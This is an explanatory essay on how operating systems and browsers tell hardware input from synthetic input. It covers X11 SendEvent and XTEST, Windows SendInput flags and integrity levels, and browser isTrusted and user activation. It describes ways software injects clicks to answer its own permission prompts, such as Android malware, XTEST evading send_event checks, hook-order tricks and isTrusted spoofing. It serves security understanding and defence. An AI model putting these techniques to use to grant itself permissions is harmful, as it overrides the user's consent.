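# How operating systems and browsers tell hardware input from synthetic input, and what AI agents change

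## How a click reaches a program, and where software can insert one

Computers receive clicks, keystrokes and touches from both devices and software. When a person presses a mouse button, the mouse sends a signal, and a device driver, the software that operates the mouse, turns it into an event. A program can also tell the operating system that a click has happened at some point on the screen without a signal from a mouse. Hardware input means an event that reached the system through a device driver, whether or not a person caused it. Synthetic input means a click, keystroke or touch that software made instead. Injection means handing a synthetic event to the system, or to another program, so that the receiver treats it as input.

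The difference between a hardware click and a synthetic one matters for permission prompts, the dialogs in which a system asks the user to allow or refuse something a program requests, such as access to the camera, the contents of the screen or a folder of documents. A prompt protects the user only if the program asking for access cannot press the button itself. For most other clicks, the difference doesn't matter.

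Suppose a video-calling program asks to use the camera. The system shows a dialog with an "Allow" button, and the user moves the pointer onto it and presses the left mouse button.

### From the mouse to the script

The mouse sends its report over USB, and a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, translates it into a standard form. The Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* describes the Linux form as a record with four fields: time, event type, code and value. Mouse buttons count as keys, so the press on "Allow" becomes a key event with the code for the left button and the value 1. Releasing the button produces a second record with the value 0. The earlier pointer movement arrived as a series of small relative changes. These records contain no reference to a dialog or window, and they have no field for the event's origin.

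Someone can insert a click before this point by plugging in a device that misreports what it is, as USB devices that imitate keyboards do. A program can get almost the same result without hardware by creating a virtual device. *uinput module*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, gives sample code for a virtual mouse that "behaves like a physical mouse". The program declares which buttons and axes the mouse has, names it, and then writes events to it, which in the sample are fifty diagonal steps of five units each. The program also sets the labels that software further along the path can read, and the sample identifies the mouse as a USB device with made-up vendor and product numbers.

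On Linux, the main obstacle to inserting a click through a virtual device is that creating the device requires administrator rights. Once it exists, its events travel the same pipeline as those from any other device, according to *input devices linux* (2025), a guide to the Linux input path. This affected the design of *OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026), an access-control system for Linux that treats local and remote sessions differently. It leaves out input devices, partly because the kernel does not reliably indicate to its own security checks whether an input event was physical or virtual.

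The kernel passes the event to the window server, which decides which program gets it. The click has no target until this point. On Wayland, the successor to the X Window System on Linux, the window server is called the compositor. According to the Wayland project's architecture page, the compositor keeps a model of what is on the screen, including any scaling or rotation of a window. It uses this model to find the window under the pointer and convert the screen position into a position inside that window. Apple's *Event Objects and Types* describes the window server doing the same job on the Mac. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *About Messages and Message Queues*, mouse and keyboard input first goes into a single system-wide queue. The system removes the events one at a time, determines which window each is for, and moves it to a queue belonging to the program that created the window.

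Many window servers also accept input from software, and how much a server can find out about an injected click depends on how it accepts that input. libei, a library for emulated input on Wayland, gives the injecting program a separate connection to the compositor, which is Wayland's window server. According to *RFC* (Hutterer, 2020), the email that proposed the library, the compositor can then tell that the input is emulated, get information about who sent it, and choose to ignore it. But Hutterer called the information about the sender "somewhat handwavy" for programs that run outside a sandbox (a confined environment that gives each program a dependable identity), because nothing an unsandboxed program reports about itself is reliable. The compositor normally feeds emulated events into the same stream as events from devices, and libei's *EI Protocol documentation* warns that ordinary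 applications cannot tell them apart.

A click reaches the program that owns the dialog as a short message giving the window, the button pressed and the position. On Windows, other programs can also post such messages straight into the queue, bypassing the driver, the kernel and the step that chooses a window, though later versions limit which programs may send messages to which others. Langweg and Kristiansen, in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction*, looked for a way to detect these forged messages on Windows XP. A program could not distinguish a message that the operating system had placed in its queue from one that another program had placed there. It could detect the forgery by reading input from an earlier point in the path, where the forged message had left no trace. But software could insert clicks at that earlier point too, and a program reading there could not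 distinguish them from genuine ones.

Any check at a single stage can, at best, recognise clicks that software inserts at that stage. A click inserted earlier looks like ordinary device input by the time it arrives, and a click inserted later never reaches the check.

The path is longer when the "Allow" button is part of a web page, such as a mail provider's page asking whether another service may read the user's mail. The operating system delivers the click to the browser's window, and the browser then finds the target. According to *The Life of an Input Event in Desktop Chrome UI*, a document for developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, the browser converts the click into its own event format and passes it either to one of its own controls or to the engine that runs the page. Chrome for Developers' *Input is coming to the Compositor* explains that the main browser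 process has only the position of a click on the page, so it sends the event's type and coordinates to the process that runs the page. That process looks up what lies under that point and runs any script the page has attached to it.

A script in the page can insert a click here by creating a click event and dispatching it to the button, without involving any other program. The browser is well placed to recognise such an event because it began inside the page and not at the browser's window. For other clicks, the browser can establish only that they came from the operating system, which is also true of clicks that a program injected at the kernel or the window server. The browser's own prompts, such as the one for the camera, are better protected from scripts because they are not part of the page, so a script in the page has no button to send the event to.

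### Device, sender and intention

Three different questions can be asked about the click on "Allow":

1. Did a device produce the event?
2. Which program sent it?
3. Did a person intend it?

Even if the operating system could prove that a click came through a driver from a real device on a USB port, a program could still be behind it. The device might be a small circuit board that presents itself as a mouse but is controlled by software, on another computer or even on the same one. The event would look the same as a click from an ordinary mouse, and the operating system could not identify the software that caused it.

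Even a keystroke from the user's own keyboard does not show that the user meant to allow anything. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes an attack on Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera that uses only real keystrokes. A web page displays the word "only" and asks the visitor to type it, supposedly to prove that the visitor is human. As soon as the visitor types the "n", the page tries to install software, and the browser asks for permission in a dialog. The visitor is already typing the rest of the word, and the "y" presses the "Yes" button. In another version, the page gets the visitor to double-click a certain spot. The first click brings up the dialog, and the second lands on "Yes", which has just appeared under the pointer.

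Checking where the event came from would not have stopped this. Firefox instead disabled the button for three seconds after the dialog appeared, long enough for a person to notice the dialog. Ruderman observed that experienced users were the most exposed, because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected. Some of them also set the delay to zero because they believed its only purpose was to make them read the dialog.

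Some security research has nonetheless treated device input as a sign of intention. *vWitness* (2020), a system for certifying what a user did on a web page, discusses two earlier designs that counted outgoing network traffic as intended if it came shortly after hardware input such as a key press. Those designs would count the download that begins just after the "y" in "only" as intended.

People also intend a lot of synthetic input, so the fact that an event is synthetic doesn't show that nobody intended it. Someone who cannot use a mouse may say "click Allow" to a voice-control program, which then makes the click. Someone who has swapped two keys on a Linux keyboard may be sending only synthetic keystrokes. *input devices linux* names eight remapping tools and notes that most, if not all, intercept the real events and write altered ones to a virtual device. The distinction is also less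 clear when someone types in a language such as Chinese, because a separate program, the input method, turns several key presses into one character. In Chromium, when the input method accepts a key press, the browser replaces the key event with a fake one and waits for the input method to deliver the text.

### Why systems allow injection at all

An operating system could in principle accept input only from hardware devices and reject any that comes from software. People with disabilities would lose the most. A screen reader reads the screen aloud to a blind user and can press the button the user chooses, and voice control lets people who cannot use their hands press buttons by speaking. Remote desktop also depends on injection, because a technician's click on one computer has to be reproduced as a synthetic click on another. Software companies use programs that generate clicks to test their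 products, and office workers record macros to fill in repetitive forms.

The X Window System's mechanism for injecting input began as a way to test the X server automatically, and *input devices linux* reports that remote desktops, task automation and password managers now use it. A feature request titled *Support libei for input emulation* adds two other uses for injected input, which are using a phone as a remote control and sharing one keyboard and mouse between several computers. According to Langweg and Kristiansen, so much software injects input because nearly all applications accept clicks, while only some offer a proper interface through which other programs can operate them. AI agents that operate a computer for their user also rely on applications accepting clicks.

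### A program that answers its own prompt

All of these helpers need to inject input, which is also what an attacker wants to do. The system shows the camera dialog so that the user, rather than the video-calling program, decides whether the program can use the camera. If the program can inject a click on "Allow", it can grant itself access, and the user may see no more than a flicker.

Malware routinely injects input. MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists Android programs that tap the screen as if they were the user. One of them, Cerberus, injects input to grant itself more permissions and to keep the user from removing it. BRATA taps on permission prompts, and TrickMo clicks through pop-ups before the user has time to react. The entry also notes that password managers legitimately use the technique to fill in text fields. The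 injected event can be identical in both cases. The two uses differ in who sent the event and whether the user wanted it, and the event itself contains little information about either.

A permission prompt needs what a US government standard from the 1980s, quoted by Langweg and Kristiansen, called a "trusted path". The standard defined this as a mechanism through which a person communicates directly with the trusted core of the system, and which "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". A dialog that accepts clicks from any source does not meet that definition.

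### Three kinds of protection

One way to protect the prompt is to attach an origin mark to each event, a flag or field that identifies where the event came from, and let the receiving program check it. The system delivers the event as usual, so programs that ignore the mark work as before, but the prompt is protected only if the program that owns the "Allow" button checks the mark and acts on it. The operating system also has to provide the mark. Langweg and Kristiansen mention a proposal to add an authenticated origin to every message on Windows, but they thought Microsoft was unlikely to adopt it because it meant changing a messaging system that had to stay compatible with a decade of older software.

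A system can also accept only hardware input at chosen prompts, such as the camera dialog, and allow synthetic events everywhere else. One of the two examples in Hutterer's email was a compositor that suspends emulated input while a password prompt is open. The other was the reverse, a software security key that may type only while a password prompt is open. With refusal, individual programs no longer have to decide whether to accept synthetic events, but somebody has to choose the protected prompts, and any program that can inject events can still answer the rest. Refusal also shuts out people who work by voice at the prompts where their decision matters most. A milder form of this objection appeared in the comments under Ruderman's article, where one reader suggested that dialogs should accept only mouse clicks and no keystrokes, and another replied that people who cannot use a mouse would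 then be unable to answer them.

The remaining approach is to restrict which programs may inject input. A program needs administrator rights, approval from the system's maker or a grant from the user before it can send input to other programs. Once it has permission, the system treats its clicks like any others. This suits screen readers, which need to reach every button. But the system must be able to tell programs apart, which Hutterer worried it could not do for software outside a sandbox, and the grant must go to the right program. The Android malware listed in MITRE ATT&CK injects taps through the system's interface for accessibility tools. MITRE ATT&CK therefore advises warning users about programs that request this access, and says organisations that manage their employees' phones can limit it to a fixed list of applications.

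## The first origin marks: X11 and Windows, 1987 to 2012

The X Window System has had an origin mark since version 11, which MIT released in 1987 and which most Linux desktops used until Wayland began to replace it. Microsoft added several such marks to Windows over the next 25 years. On both systems, the program that owns the "Allow" button can get some information about how a click reached it, but software can also send the click by a route that leaves no mark.

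### SendEvent and the bit that the server forces

Programs on X connect as clients to a window server, the X server. MIT's *RFC 1013* (1987), an early text of the protocol, describes a request named SendEvent, which lets a client send an event to another client's window. The sender picks the destination, which can be a particular window, the window under the pointer or the window with the keyboard focus. The sender also writes the event itself, including the button, the position and the time. The server doesn't check these details, and its only change before passing the event on is to switch on the highest bit of the event's code.

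The code is a one-byte number for the kind of event, and a mouse button press has the code 4. The highest bit is worth 128, so a press from the mouse arrives as 4 and a press from SendEvent arrives as 132. Most programs use a library, Xlib, that turns this bit into a field named send_event. According to Tribblix's *XSendEvent(3)*, a copy of the library's manual page, the server sets that field to true whatever the sender writes in it. A sender therefore can't pass off a SendEvent click as one from the mouse.

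The field protects a program only if that program checks it. Xterm, the standard terminal window for X, does. According to Tribblix's *XTERM(1)*, xterm discards key and button events that came through SendEvent unless its allowSendEvents setting is on, and the setting is off by default. The manual page calls accepting these events a "very large security hole". Anyone who can type into a terminal can run commands as the user, including on any other computer the user has logged in to from that window. In current versions, turning the setting on also disables the control sequences that programs inside the terminal use to change its colours, fonts and title.

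Other programs were less strict. In 2004 a user of the Sawfish window manager found that his synthetic events worked in the Mozilla browser but not in xterm, which he thought was the only program where they failed. Turning on the setting in xterm's menu fixed this. Mellor (2004) then warned on the Sawfish mailing list that the setting was off by default because it was a security hole.

### Wiggins moves the check into the server

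In May 1996 the X Consortium, which then maintained X, published *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (Wiggins, 1996), a review of what a hostile program could do once it had connected to the server. Wiggins went through the protocol's 120 requests and proposed a defence for most of the dangers he found. He noted that a client could use SendEvent to send events of any type to other clients' windows. He wrote that the receiving clients could detect such events, "but we cannot assume that they will".

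An origin mark that the receiving program has to check protects only the programs that check it. If a user's terminal checks the mark but thirty other programs don't, a hostile client can still operate those thirty.

Instead, Wiggins wanted the server to ignore SendEvent requests from clients it did not trust, unless the event was a ClientMessage, a general-purpose message that programs use to communicate with each other. These messages do not represent clicks or keystrokes, and blocking them would have broken copying and pasting between programs, drag and drop in Motif (a widely used interface toolkit) and some input methods. Wiggins was not sure the exception was safe and left a note asking whether it opened "too big a hole".

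Wiggins also described an attack in which a hostile client lays an invisible window over another program's window and collects everything the user types. The client then forwards the keystrokes to the program underneath, which continues to work, so the user notices nothing. If the client forwards them with SendEvent, they arrive with the mark, and xterm would discard them. Wiggins pointed out that the attacker could use an "input synthesis extension" instead.

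His defence required the server to sort its clients into trusted and untrusted. Trusted clients could do everything X clients had always done, and the server would protect them from untrusted clients, but not untrusted clients from each other. Window managers had to be trusted because they move other programs' windows.

*Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996) describes the version of this scheme that the X Consortium adopted that November. A client asks the server for a new credential and starts the suspect program with it. By default, any program that connects with this credential is untrusted. If the program names a window belonging to a trusted client, the server replies that no such window exists. The rule thus depends mainly on who owns the target window, whereas the earlier proposal's rule depended on the type of event. An untrusted client can still use SendEvent on the root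 window, which fills the screen behind the others, but only for three types of event, none of which is a click or a keystroke.

The specification also covered extensions, the optional parts of X that add new requests. The server hides from untrusted clients every extension that its developers do not consider safe. If an untrusted client guesses a hidden extension's number and tries to use it, the request fails.

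If the video-calling program had run as an untrusted client and the camera dialog as a trusted one, the program could not have sent a click to the dialog. But hardly anyone ran programs this way. Daniel Stone wrote in *GUI/App level isolation in Xserver/Linux* (2011), a discussion in the X project's bug tracker, that the security extension was "pretty neglected since no-one bothered using it". He was answering a request for stronger isolation between programs, and objected that it would break keyboard shortcuts, pop-up menus, the clipboard and many input methods.

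According to OSnews, Peter Hofmann tried the extension again in 2025 and found that untrusted programs could use only two other extensions, so they lacked 3D acceleration, screen scaling and correct keyboard layouts. Users could not copy text from an untrusted program and paste it anywhere else. Firefox ran without trouble, but many programs did not work at all. Hofmann's main complaint was that two classes are too few, because a browser and a sandboxed program that both run as untrusted can spy on each other. *Xnamespace extension v1.0* (Weigelt, 2025) describes an attempt to fix this by dividing X clients into several groups that cannot send each other messages, apart from one unrestricted root group.

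### XTEST inserts the click earlier

XTEST, the extension that could supply unmarked input, already existed. Drake specified it in *XTEST Extension Protocol*, following proposals he had made in 1991, as a way to test the X server with nobody at the keyboard. SendEvent is not much use for testing the server because it skips the part that deals with devices. XTEST lets a client produce pointer movements, clicks and keystrokes much as if "a cooperative user" were at the machine.

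A client does this with a request named XTestFakeInput. It specifies the type of event, the key or button, an optional delay in milliseconds and, for a pointer movement, a position. The server uses the pointer's position to work out which window receives a click, as it would for a real mouse, so the client does not name one. The button number refers to the physical button, so if a left-handed user has swapped the mouse buttons, the server swaps the fake press too. Fake keystrokes can trigger keyboard shortcuts just as real ones can.

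The server sets the send_event bit when it handles a SendEvent request. An XTEST click doesn't go through SendEvent, so it reaches the dialog with send_event false, like a mouse click. The one possible difference Drake mentioned is that the server might omit fake movements from its record of recent pointer positions. A dialog could hardly rely on that, since X servers don't have to keep this record and it covers only movements, not clicks.

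In a June 1999 report to Red Hat, *gnome-terminal allows send events by default*, daryll (1999) complained that gnome-terminal, another terminal program, accepted SendEvent keystrokes. An intruder who had connected to the user's X server could type commands into a window logged in to another computer, and so spread from one machine to the next. To prevent this, daryll asked for a setting like xterm's.

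Owen Taylor, who handled the report for Red Hat, replied that the setting might be worth adding one day but could give "a false sense of security". He said a hostile client could also fake a drag and drop into a file manager, type commands into the Emacs editor, delete files through many programs' file dialogs, or get a mail program to attach the system's password file. He added that the usual X server on Linux enabled XTEST by default, and that a client could use it to "circumvent the whole send_event field", if he was not mistaken. Alan Cox, another Linux developer, said that the X Consortium's answer was to use the security extension rather than fix applications one by one. Red Hat closed the report in August without changing gnome-terminal, reasoning that the right solution was to secure the display.

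Even xterm's check had a hole. Weimer (2005), in *A short warning on the X11 Editres protocol*, pointed out that an attacker could turn on allowSendEvents through Editres and then send keystrokes. Editres is a protocol that lets one X program change the interface settings of another running program, and xterm supported it because of the toolkit its developers had used. Weimer thought the hole was minor and mainly wanted the manual corrected, having already tried to settle the matter quietly. Two days later v Waveren (2005) replied that closing the hole would not achieve much, because XTEST was available almost everywhere. He advised never mixing programs with different privileges in one X session, and preferably not even with the security extension.

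The X developers could have turned XTEST off, but disabled users had come to depend on it. In the slide deck *Securing X*, Packard lists disabling all testing extensions by default among the "simple security fixes", then notes that this "breaks accessibility". Wayland later had to provide a replacement for XTEST.

An OSnews reader raised a more basic objection to this defence in 2025, arguing that programs running under the same user account can already change each other's files and startup settings, so separating their windows achieves little without a sandbox. Another replied that attacks through the screen and keyboard are much easier, and that people do their banking there. On injection, the first reader is right about anything a program can reach through the user's files, since it doesn't need to click on a dialog to get it. The objection doesn't apply to the camera if the system blocks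 the program from using it until someone presses "Allow".

### SendInput and the injected flags on Windows

A Windows program can send a click directly to another program's window as a message, the method that Langweg and Kristiansen studied on Windows XP. It can also call SendInput, which passes key and mouse events to Windows to be routed like events from a device. Two older functions, keybd_event and mouse_event, do the same. Macro programs use these functions, as do many accessibility tools and, more recently, computer-use agents.

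Windows marks synthetic events, but a program has to install a low-level hook to read the mark. The hook is a function in the program that Windows calls each time it is about to put a key or mouse event into a program's queue. According to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc function*, the hook can let the event continue or block it by returning a nonzero value. Microsoft's *LowLevelMouseProc function* describes the same arrangement for the mouse, where an event counts as "injected" if it comes from a call to mouse_event rather than from the mouse driver.

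Windows gives the hook a record of each event, which includes a number whose individual bits serve as flags. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* lists the flags for the keyboard. The mouse record has equivalent flags, but one of them is in a different place:

| Meaning | Keyboard record | Mouse record |
|---|---|---|
| A program injected the event | bit 4 (value 16) | bit 0 (value 1) |
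| The injecting program had a lower integrity level | bit 1 (value 2) | bit 1 (value 2) |

Windows never sets the lower-integrity flag without the general one, so a mouse event from a less privileged program has the value 3. In the keyboard record, bit 0 instead marks an "extended" key, such as one on the numeric keypad, so keyboard code that reused the mouse test would treat these keys as injected.

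Integrity levels are the basis of User Interface Privilege Isolation, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. Every running program has a level. Programs the user starts normally run at medium, those the user has approved to run as administrator run at high, and some confined programs, such as parts of a browser, run at low. A program can inject input only into programs at its own level or below, and Windows also blocks most messages sent upwards. If a medium program calls SendInput while the pointer is over a high program's dialog, the dialog never receives the click, and SendInput's return value does not indicate why. Screen readers can get around this rule with a privilege called UIAccess, which they need because blind users also have to operate programs that run as administrator. The developer requests the privilege in the program's manifest, a file that describes the program to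 Windows, and signs the program. Someone with administrator rights then installs it in a protected folder such as Program Files.

Privilege isolation protects an administrator's dialog from the video-calling program, but it does not protect a dialog at the medium level, where that program and most of the user's other programs run. The lower-integrity flag can still be useful to a high-level program with a hook, because the hook also receives input bound for less privileged windows, which isolation does not block.

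The flags are useful even in software that nobody is trying to deceive. NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, uses a keyboard hook to catch its own commands, and sometimes it has to send a keystroke on to the application. Without the injected flag, it could catch the keystroke it had just sent and handle it a second time. NVDA also lets users choose whether it processes keystrokes from other applications, such as on-screen keyboards and speech recognition programs.

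A programmer named Sullivan used the flag to block physical input instead. He explained in *Keyboard Filter Driver. Identify 'injected' input?*, a 2016 forum discussion, that his program blocked every keystroke that was not injected, which disabled the physical keyboard while the program was active. This worked until a customer also ran a program that had a hook for keyboard shortcuts. Windows calls the most recently installed hook first, so if the customer started the shortcut program last, it received the user's keystrokes before Sullivan's program could block them. He considered moving his check into a keyboard driver, but others replied that the driver's records have no field for injected input and that injected events do not pass through the keyboard driver anyway.

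### Why a hook makes a poor guard

The order of the hooks, a nuisance for Sullivan's customer, is a serious weakness in a security check. Microsoft recommends that each hook pass the event to the next one and warns that other hooks may not be notified otherwise, but a program can ignore this advice. An attacker can install a hook after the guarding program has installed its own, then let the injected click reach the dialog without passing it to the guarding program's hook.

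A guarding program can also lose its hook. Windows calls the hook inside the program that installed it and waits for an answer, so a slow hook would hold up the user's typing. Microsoft therefore sets a time limit, which Windows reads from the user's registry settings and which, since a 2017 version of Windows 10, cannot exceed one second. If the hook takes too long, Windows moves on to the next one. Windows 7 and later versions may also remove the slow hook altogether, and the program has no way to find out, so it may run for days without its check. An attacker who can slow the program down, perhaps by keeping the processor busy, may be able to cause this deliberately.

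A click sent directly to the dialog as a message doesn't reach the hook, which is not a security boundary. Microsoft advises most programs that monitor the user's input to use the raw input interface instead, because it doesn't make the system wait.

### Windows 8 attaches the origin to the message

Windows 8, released in 2012, added GetCurrentInputMessageSource, a function that programs can call to learn the source of the message they are handling. According to Microsoft, it returns the kind of device, such as a mouse or a touchscreen, and an origin value. A dialog can call it when a click arrives, before acting on it. Because the function needs no hook, the program doesn't risk missing a hook's time limit or having another program's hook interfere.

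Microsoft defines four origin values:

- **Unavailable (0):** Windows has not identified the source.
- **Hardware (1):** the message came from a device, or a program with UIAccess injected it.
- **Injected (2):** a program without UIAccess injected it through SendInput.
- **System (4):** Windows itself injected it.

The value "hardware" therefore also covers any click that an approved accessibility program makes, even if no device was involved. Microsoft's page doesn't give a reason, but the purpose is probably to let a screen reader with UIAccess keep working without special treatment if developers begin to refuse "injected" clicks. As a result, a dialog can't use this value to tell whether a click came from a physical device or from a screen reader or other software that has obtained UIAccess.

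Microsoft's description of the injected flag for hooks, by contrast, makes no exception for UIAccess. By these two definitions, the same click from a screen reader can be marked "injected" for a program with a hook and "hardware" for the dialog that receives it.

Microsoft had separated hardware from software input differently in Windows CE, an earlier operating system for handheld and embedded devices. From version 2.0 on, Windows CE had a function named GetMessageSource, which dealt only with keyboard messages and was meant for devices with both a physical and an on-screen keyboard. According to Microsoft's *GetMessageSource (Windows CE 5.0)*, a keystroke counted as hardware if it came from the keyboard driver or from keybd_event, and as software if another program had posted it as a message. On desktop Windows, keybd_event is a standard example of injection, so a check moved from one system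 to the other would have classified the same call differently.

None of these functions can detect a virtual device. Windows sets the injected flag when a program calls a function such as SendInput, but events from a virtual mouse arrive through a driver, like those from a real mouse, and don't carry the flag. Installing such a driver normally requires administrator rights, which is an obstacle for malware but not for a remote-control product that the user has chosen to install.

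### The click on "Allow", route by route

Suppose the camera dialog belongs to an X11 program and the video-calling program is connected to the same server, with no security extension in use. If the user presses the mouse button, the dialog receives an event with code 4 and send_event set to false.

The video-calling program can use SendEvent to send a press directly to the dialog's window without moving the pointer. That press has code 132 and send_event set to true, and a dialog that follows xterm's rule would discard it. With XTEST, the program first moves the pointer onto "Allow" and then fakes a left-button press. The dialog receives code 4 with send_event set to false, just as it does when the user clicks. A virtual mouse in the Linux kernel produces the same result, but the program would need administrator rights to create one, which it doesn't need to use XTEST.

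On Windows, the outcome depends on both the sender's privileges and the function it uses. The table assumes that the dialog runs at the medium level and that any hook is working.

| How the click is made | Flags in a mouse hook | Answer from the Windows 8 function |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses a real mouse button | none | hardware |
| A program works a virtual mouse through a driver | none | hardware |
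| A medium-level program calls SendInput | injected | injected |
| A UIAccess program calls SendInput | injected | hardware |
| A low-level program calls SendInput | no click reaches the dialog | no click reaches the dialog |
| A medium-level program sends the dialog a message | the hook does not run | device type unavailable |

A dialog that accepts only input marked "hardware" would reject any input the video-calling program sent through SendInput. It would accept a click from a screen reader with UIAccess, which is probably what the screen reader's user wants, but reject one from a voice-control program whose developer had never obtained UIAccess.

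## Browser events before AI agents: isTrusted and user activation

A web page can contain scripts from the site, its advertisers or an attacker. Browsers let these scripts create mouse and keyboard events, so browsers must distinguish script-generated clicks from clicks that arrive through the browser's window. In January 2005, Mozilla (2005) disclosed that early versions of Firefox could not do this. Alt-clicking a link in those versions downloaded a file without asking, so a malicious page could fake an Alt-click and put a program on the visitor's desktop.

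That July, Mozilla reported that fake events could also operate parts of the browser's own interface, such as switching tabs or entering full-screen mode. Until then, each function in the interface had to reject fake events itself. Mozilla's fix stopped these events from reaching the interface. Wiggins had proposed much the same change for X in 1996.

### What isTrusted records

Scripts in a page can also check where an event came from. Each event is a JavaScript object with a read-only property, isTrusted. The DOM Standard, which defines how browsers present pages and events to scripts, says isTrusted is "true if event was dispatched by the user agent, and false otherwise" (quoted in Ito, 2016). "User agent" is the standards' term for a browser. If a script creates an event and sends it with dispatchEvent, isTrusted is false.

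Firefox had the `isTrusted` property before the standard did. A 2010 draft from the W3C, the main standards body for the web, called it "trusted". *Consider changing 'trusted' to 'isTrusted'* (Schepers, 2010) records that a reviewer asked for Firefox's name because some pages seemed to use it already, and that the W3C agreed.

*Make Event.isTrusted Unforgeable* (dhtmlkitchen, 2011) showed that a script in Firefox could fake an event's isTrusted value. The script created a click event, added its own isTrusted property that always returned true, and dispatched the event. Any other script that read isTrusted on that event got "true". This worked because Firefox kept the real property on a prototype, a shared object from which all events inherit. JavaScript looks for a property on the event itself before checking the prototype, so it found the script's version first.

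dhtmlkitchen filed this as a security hole, thinking that a forged click might get past the pop-up blocker. It didn't, because Firefox's own code reads an internal flag that page scripts can't change. Mozilla's developers closed the report as invalid.

About two years later a commenter reopened it with the example of a bank. Malware on a customer's computer may be able to add a script to the bank's page but not replace the bank's own script. The bank's script could then reject synthetic clicks, but only if isTrusted was reliable. The standard's editors made the property "unforgeable", and Firefox 27 implemented this by putting it on each event object in a form that scripts can't redefine.

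A hostile script can still deceive the code that reads the property. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Buchanan, 2015) proposed adding isTrusted to Chrome. In the Chrome developers' thread that followed, one participant suggested that a shop could use it to protect a "Purchase" button. Boris Zbarsky, a Firefox developer, pointed out that a hostile script could replace addEventListener, the function the shop's script calls to register for clicks, and then pass the shop's script invented objects in place of real events. All scripts in a page share one environment, so the bank's check works only against malware that does not alter that environment.

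Chrome added isTrusted mainly for extensions. An extension's script normally runs in an "isolated world", a separate JavaScript environment on the same page, where the page can't replace the script's functions. Google's Password Alert, an extension that warns people who type their Google password into another site, had to distinguish the user's keystrokes from ones generated by the page's scripts.

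Several developers disliked the name "isTrusted". Rick Byers of the Chrome team said in the thread that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would be closer to the definition. Developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, had raised the same problem in response to a patch for the property in Seidel (2012), *WebKit should expose the DOM 4 Event.isTrusted property*. One of them worried that the name would suggest WebKit had solved clickjacking, in which a page tricks the user into clicking something hidden or disguised. Adam Barth replied that he had liked the idea of a property that always returned false, since "None of these events can really be trusted." WebKit added a working version in 2016.

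### A fake click and the trusted events after it

The definition is harder to apply when a script asks the browser to do something and the browser then produces the event. Nadel, in *Exploring Event.isTrusted In JavaScript*, built a small page to try several cases:

| Cause | Event | isTrusted |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicks a button | click | true |
| A script calls click() on a link | click | false |
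| A script calls focus() on a button | focusin | true |
| A script calls requestSubmit() on a form | submit | true |

Suppose the "Allow" button on a mail provider's page submits a form, and a hostile script calls click() on the button. The click event is untrusted, but the browser still submits the form, and the resulting submit event is trusted. If the provider's script checks isTrusted only on the submit event, it will accept the request.

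The browser submits the form because synthesized clicks are an exception. Other untrusted events normally don't trigger the browser's built-in response, so a fake keystroke doesn't put a letter in a text box. Browsers kept the exception for compatibility with older pages. Kacmarcik (2014), an editor of the events specification, found it odd that synthesized clicks are untrusted but still work, and could not say why they should be.

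Chrome adopted the general rule only in 2016. In *Intent to Ship*, Tapuska (2016) reported that fewer than one in a million page visits involved an untrusted event that triggered a built-in response. The change blocked some of the ways scripts could steal keyboard focus. It also broke drop-down menus on Android for sites that used FastClick, a library that made taps respond faster.

Michalski (2014), in *isTrusted in the events generated by the methods*, asked why click() was treated differently from focus() and submit(). Ian Hickson, then the editor of the HTML Standard, answered, "Click is not trusted so that it can't open popups." A focus event can't open a popup, so its isTrusted value had mattered less. Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the DOM Standard, thought trusted events were supposed to be responses to user input, and asked whether he was misremembering.

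Hickson defended the trusted focus events because the focus really does move when a script moves it, whereas a fake focus event dispatched by a script reports a change that never happened. Michalski wanted a field with more values, to distinguish events a script had constructed, events that followed from a script's call and events that came directly from the user. The standard didn't adopt it. Hickson instead closed some remaining ways for scripts to open pop-ups through "reset" and "change" events.

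Two years later van Kesteren (2016) concluded that basically any event the browser dispatches is trusted, with click() as a notable exception, and that "there's not really a simple rule here". "Trusted" therefore means that the browser made the event, whether or not a person did anything.

### User activation

Browsers now rely on a separate record for pop-ups and similar features, called user activation, which shows whether the user has interacted with a page. According to WHATWG's *User interaction*, part of the HTML Standard, user activation is meant to prevent abuse of features that could annoy users, such as pop-ups and phone vibration.

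Only a few events count. A WebKit bug report by Nguyen (2023) quotes the standard's list, and every event on it must have isTrusted set to true:

- pressing a key, except Escape and shortcuts that the browser reserves for itself
- pressing a mouse button
- lifting a finger or pen from the screen

The click event is not on the list because the browser already recorded the activation when the user pressed the mouse button. MDN's *Transient activation* explains that moving the mouse or turning its wheel doesn't count either, since people may do these things without meaning to interact with the page.

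The browser stores the time of the last activation for each window. Call that time T, the current time t, and the length of time for which an activation lasts d. The standard defines two main states:

- **Sticky activation** holds when t ≥ T. The user has interacted with the page at some point.
- **Transient activation** holds when T ≤ t < T + d. The user has interacted with it recently.

T starts at positive infinity, so neither condition holds on a new page. A key press sets T to the current time, and both become true. After d has passed, only sticky activation remains. Under the standard, d should be at most a few seconds, so that the user can connect the page's action with their own. Chrome uses five seconds, according to a figure last checked in June 2025 on text/plain, a blog about browsers.

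Some features also consume the activation, which means the browser sets T to negative infinity. The sticky condition still holds, but the transient one fails until the user acts again. WebKit's *The User Activation API* gives the example of a button whose script opens the system's sharing menu and then tries to open a new window. The sharing menu consumes the activation, so the window doesn't open. If opening a window didn't consume the activation, a page could open dozens of pop-ups after a single click.

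A third form, history-action activation, covers features that can interfere with the Back button. It has no time limit, but a page can use it only once before the user must interact again.

Many features depend on one of these states. text/plain's list includes opening a pop-up, going full screen, writing to the clipboard, asking the user for a file to upload and starting another application. A gesture can also let the password manager fill in a username and password where the page's scripts can read them. Playing sound through the Web Audio interface needs only sticky activation.

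When a user presses the mouse in a frame (a page embedded in another page), the browser activates that frame, the pages that contain it and any frames inside it from the same site. Consuming the activation clears the transient state everywhere in the tab. This rule is meant to stop a malicious site from nesting many frames and getting a separate pop-up from each after one click.

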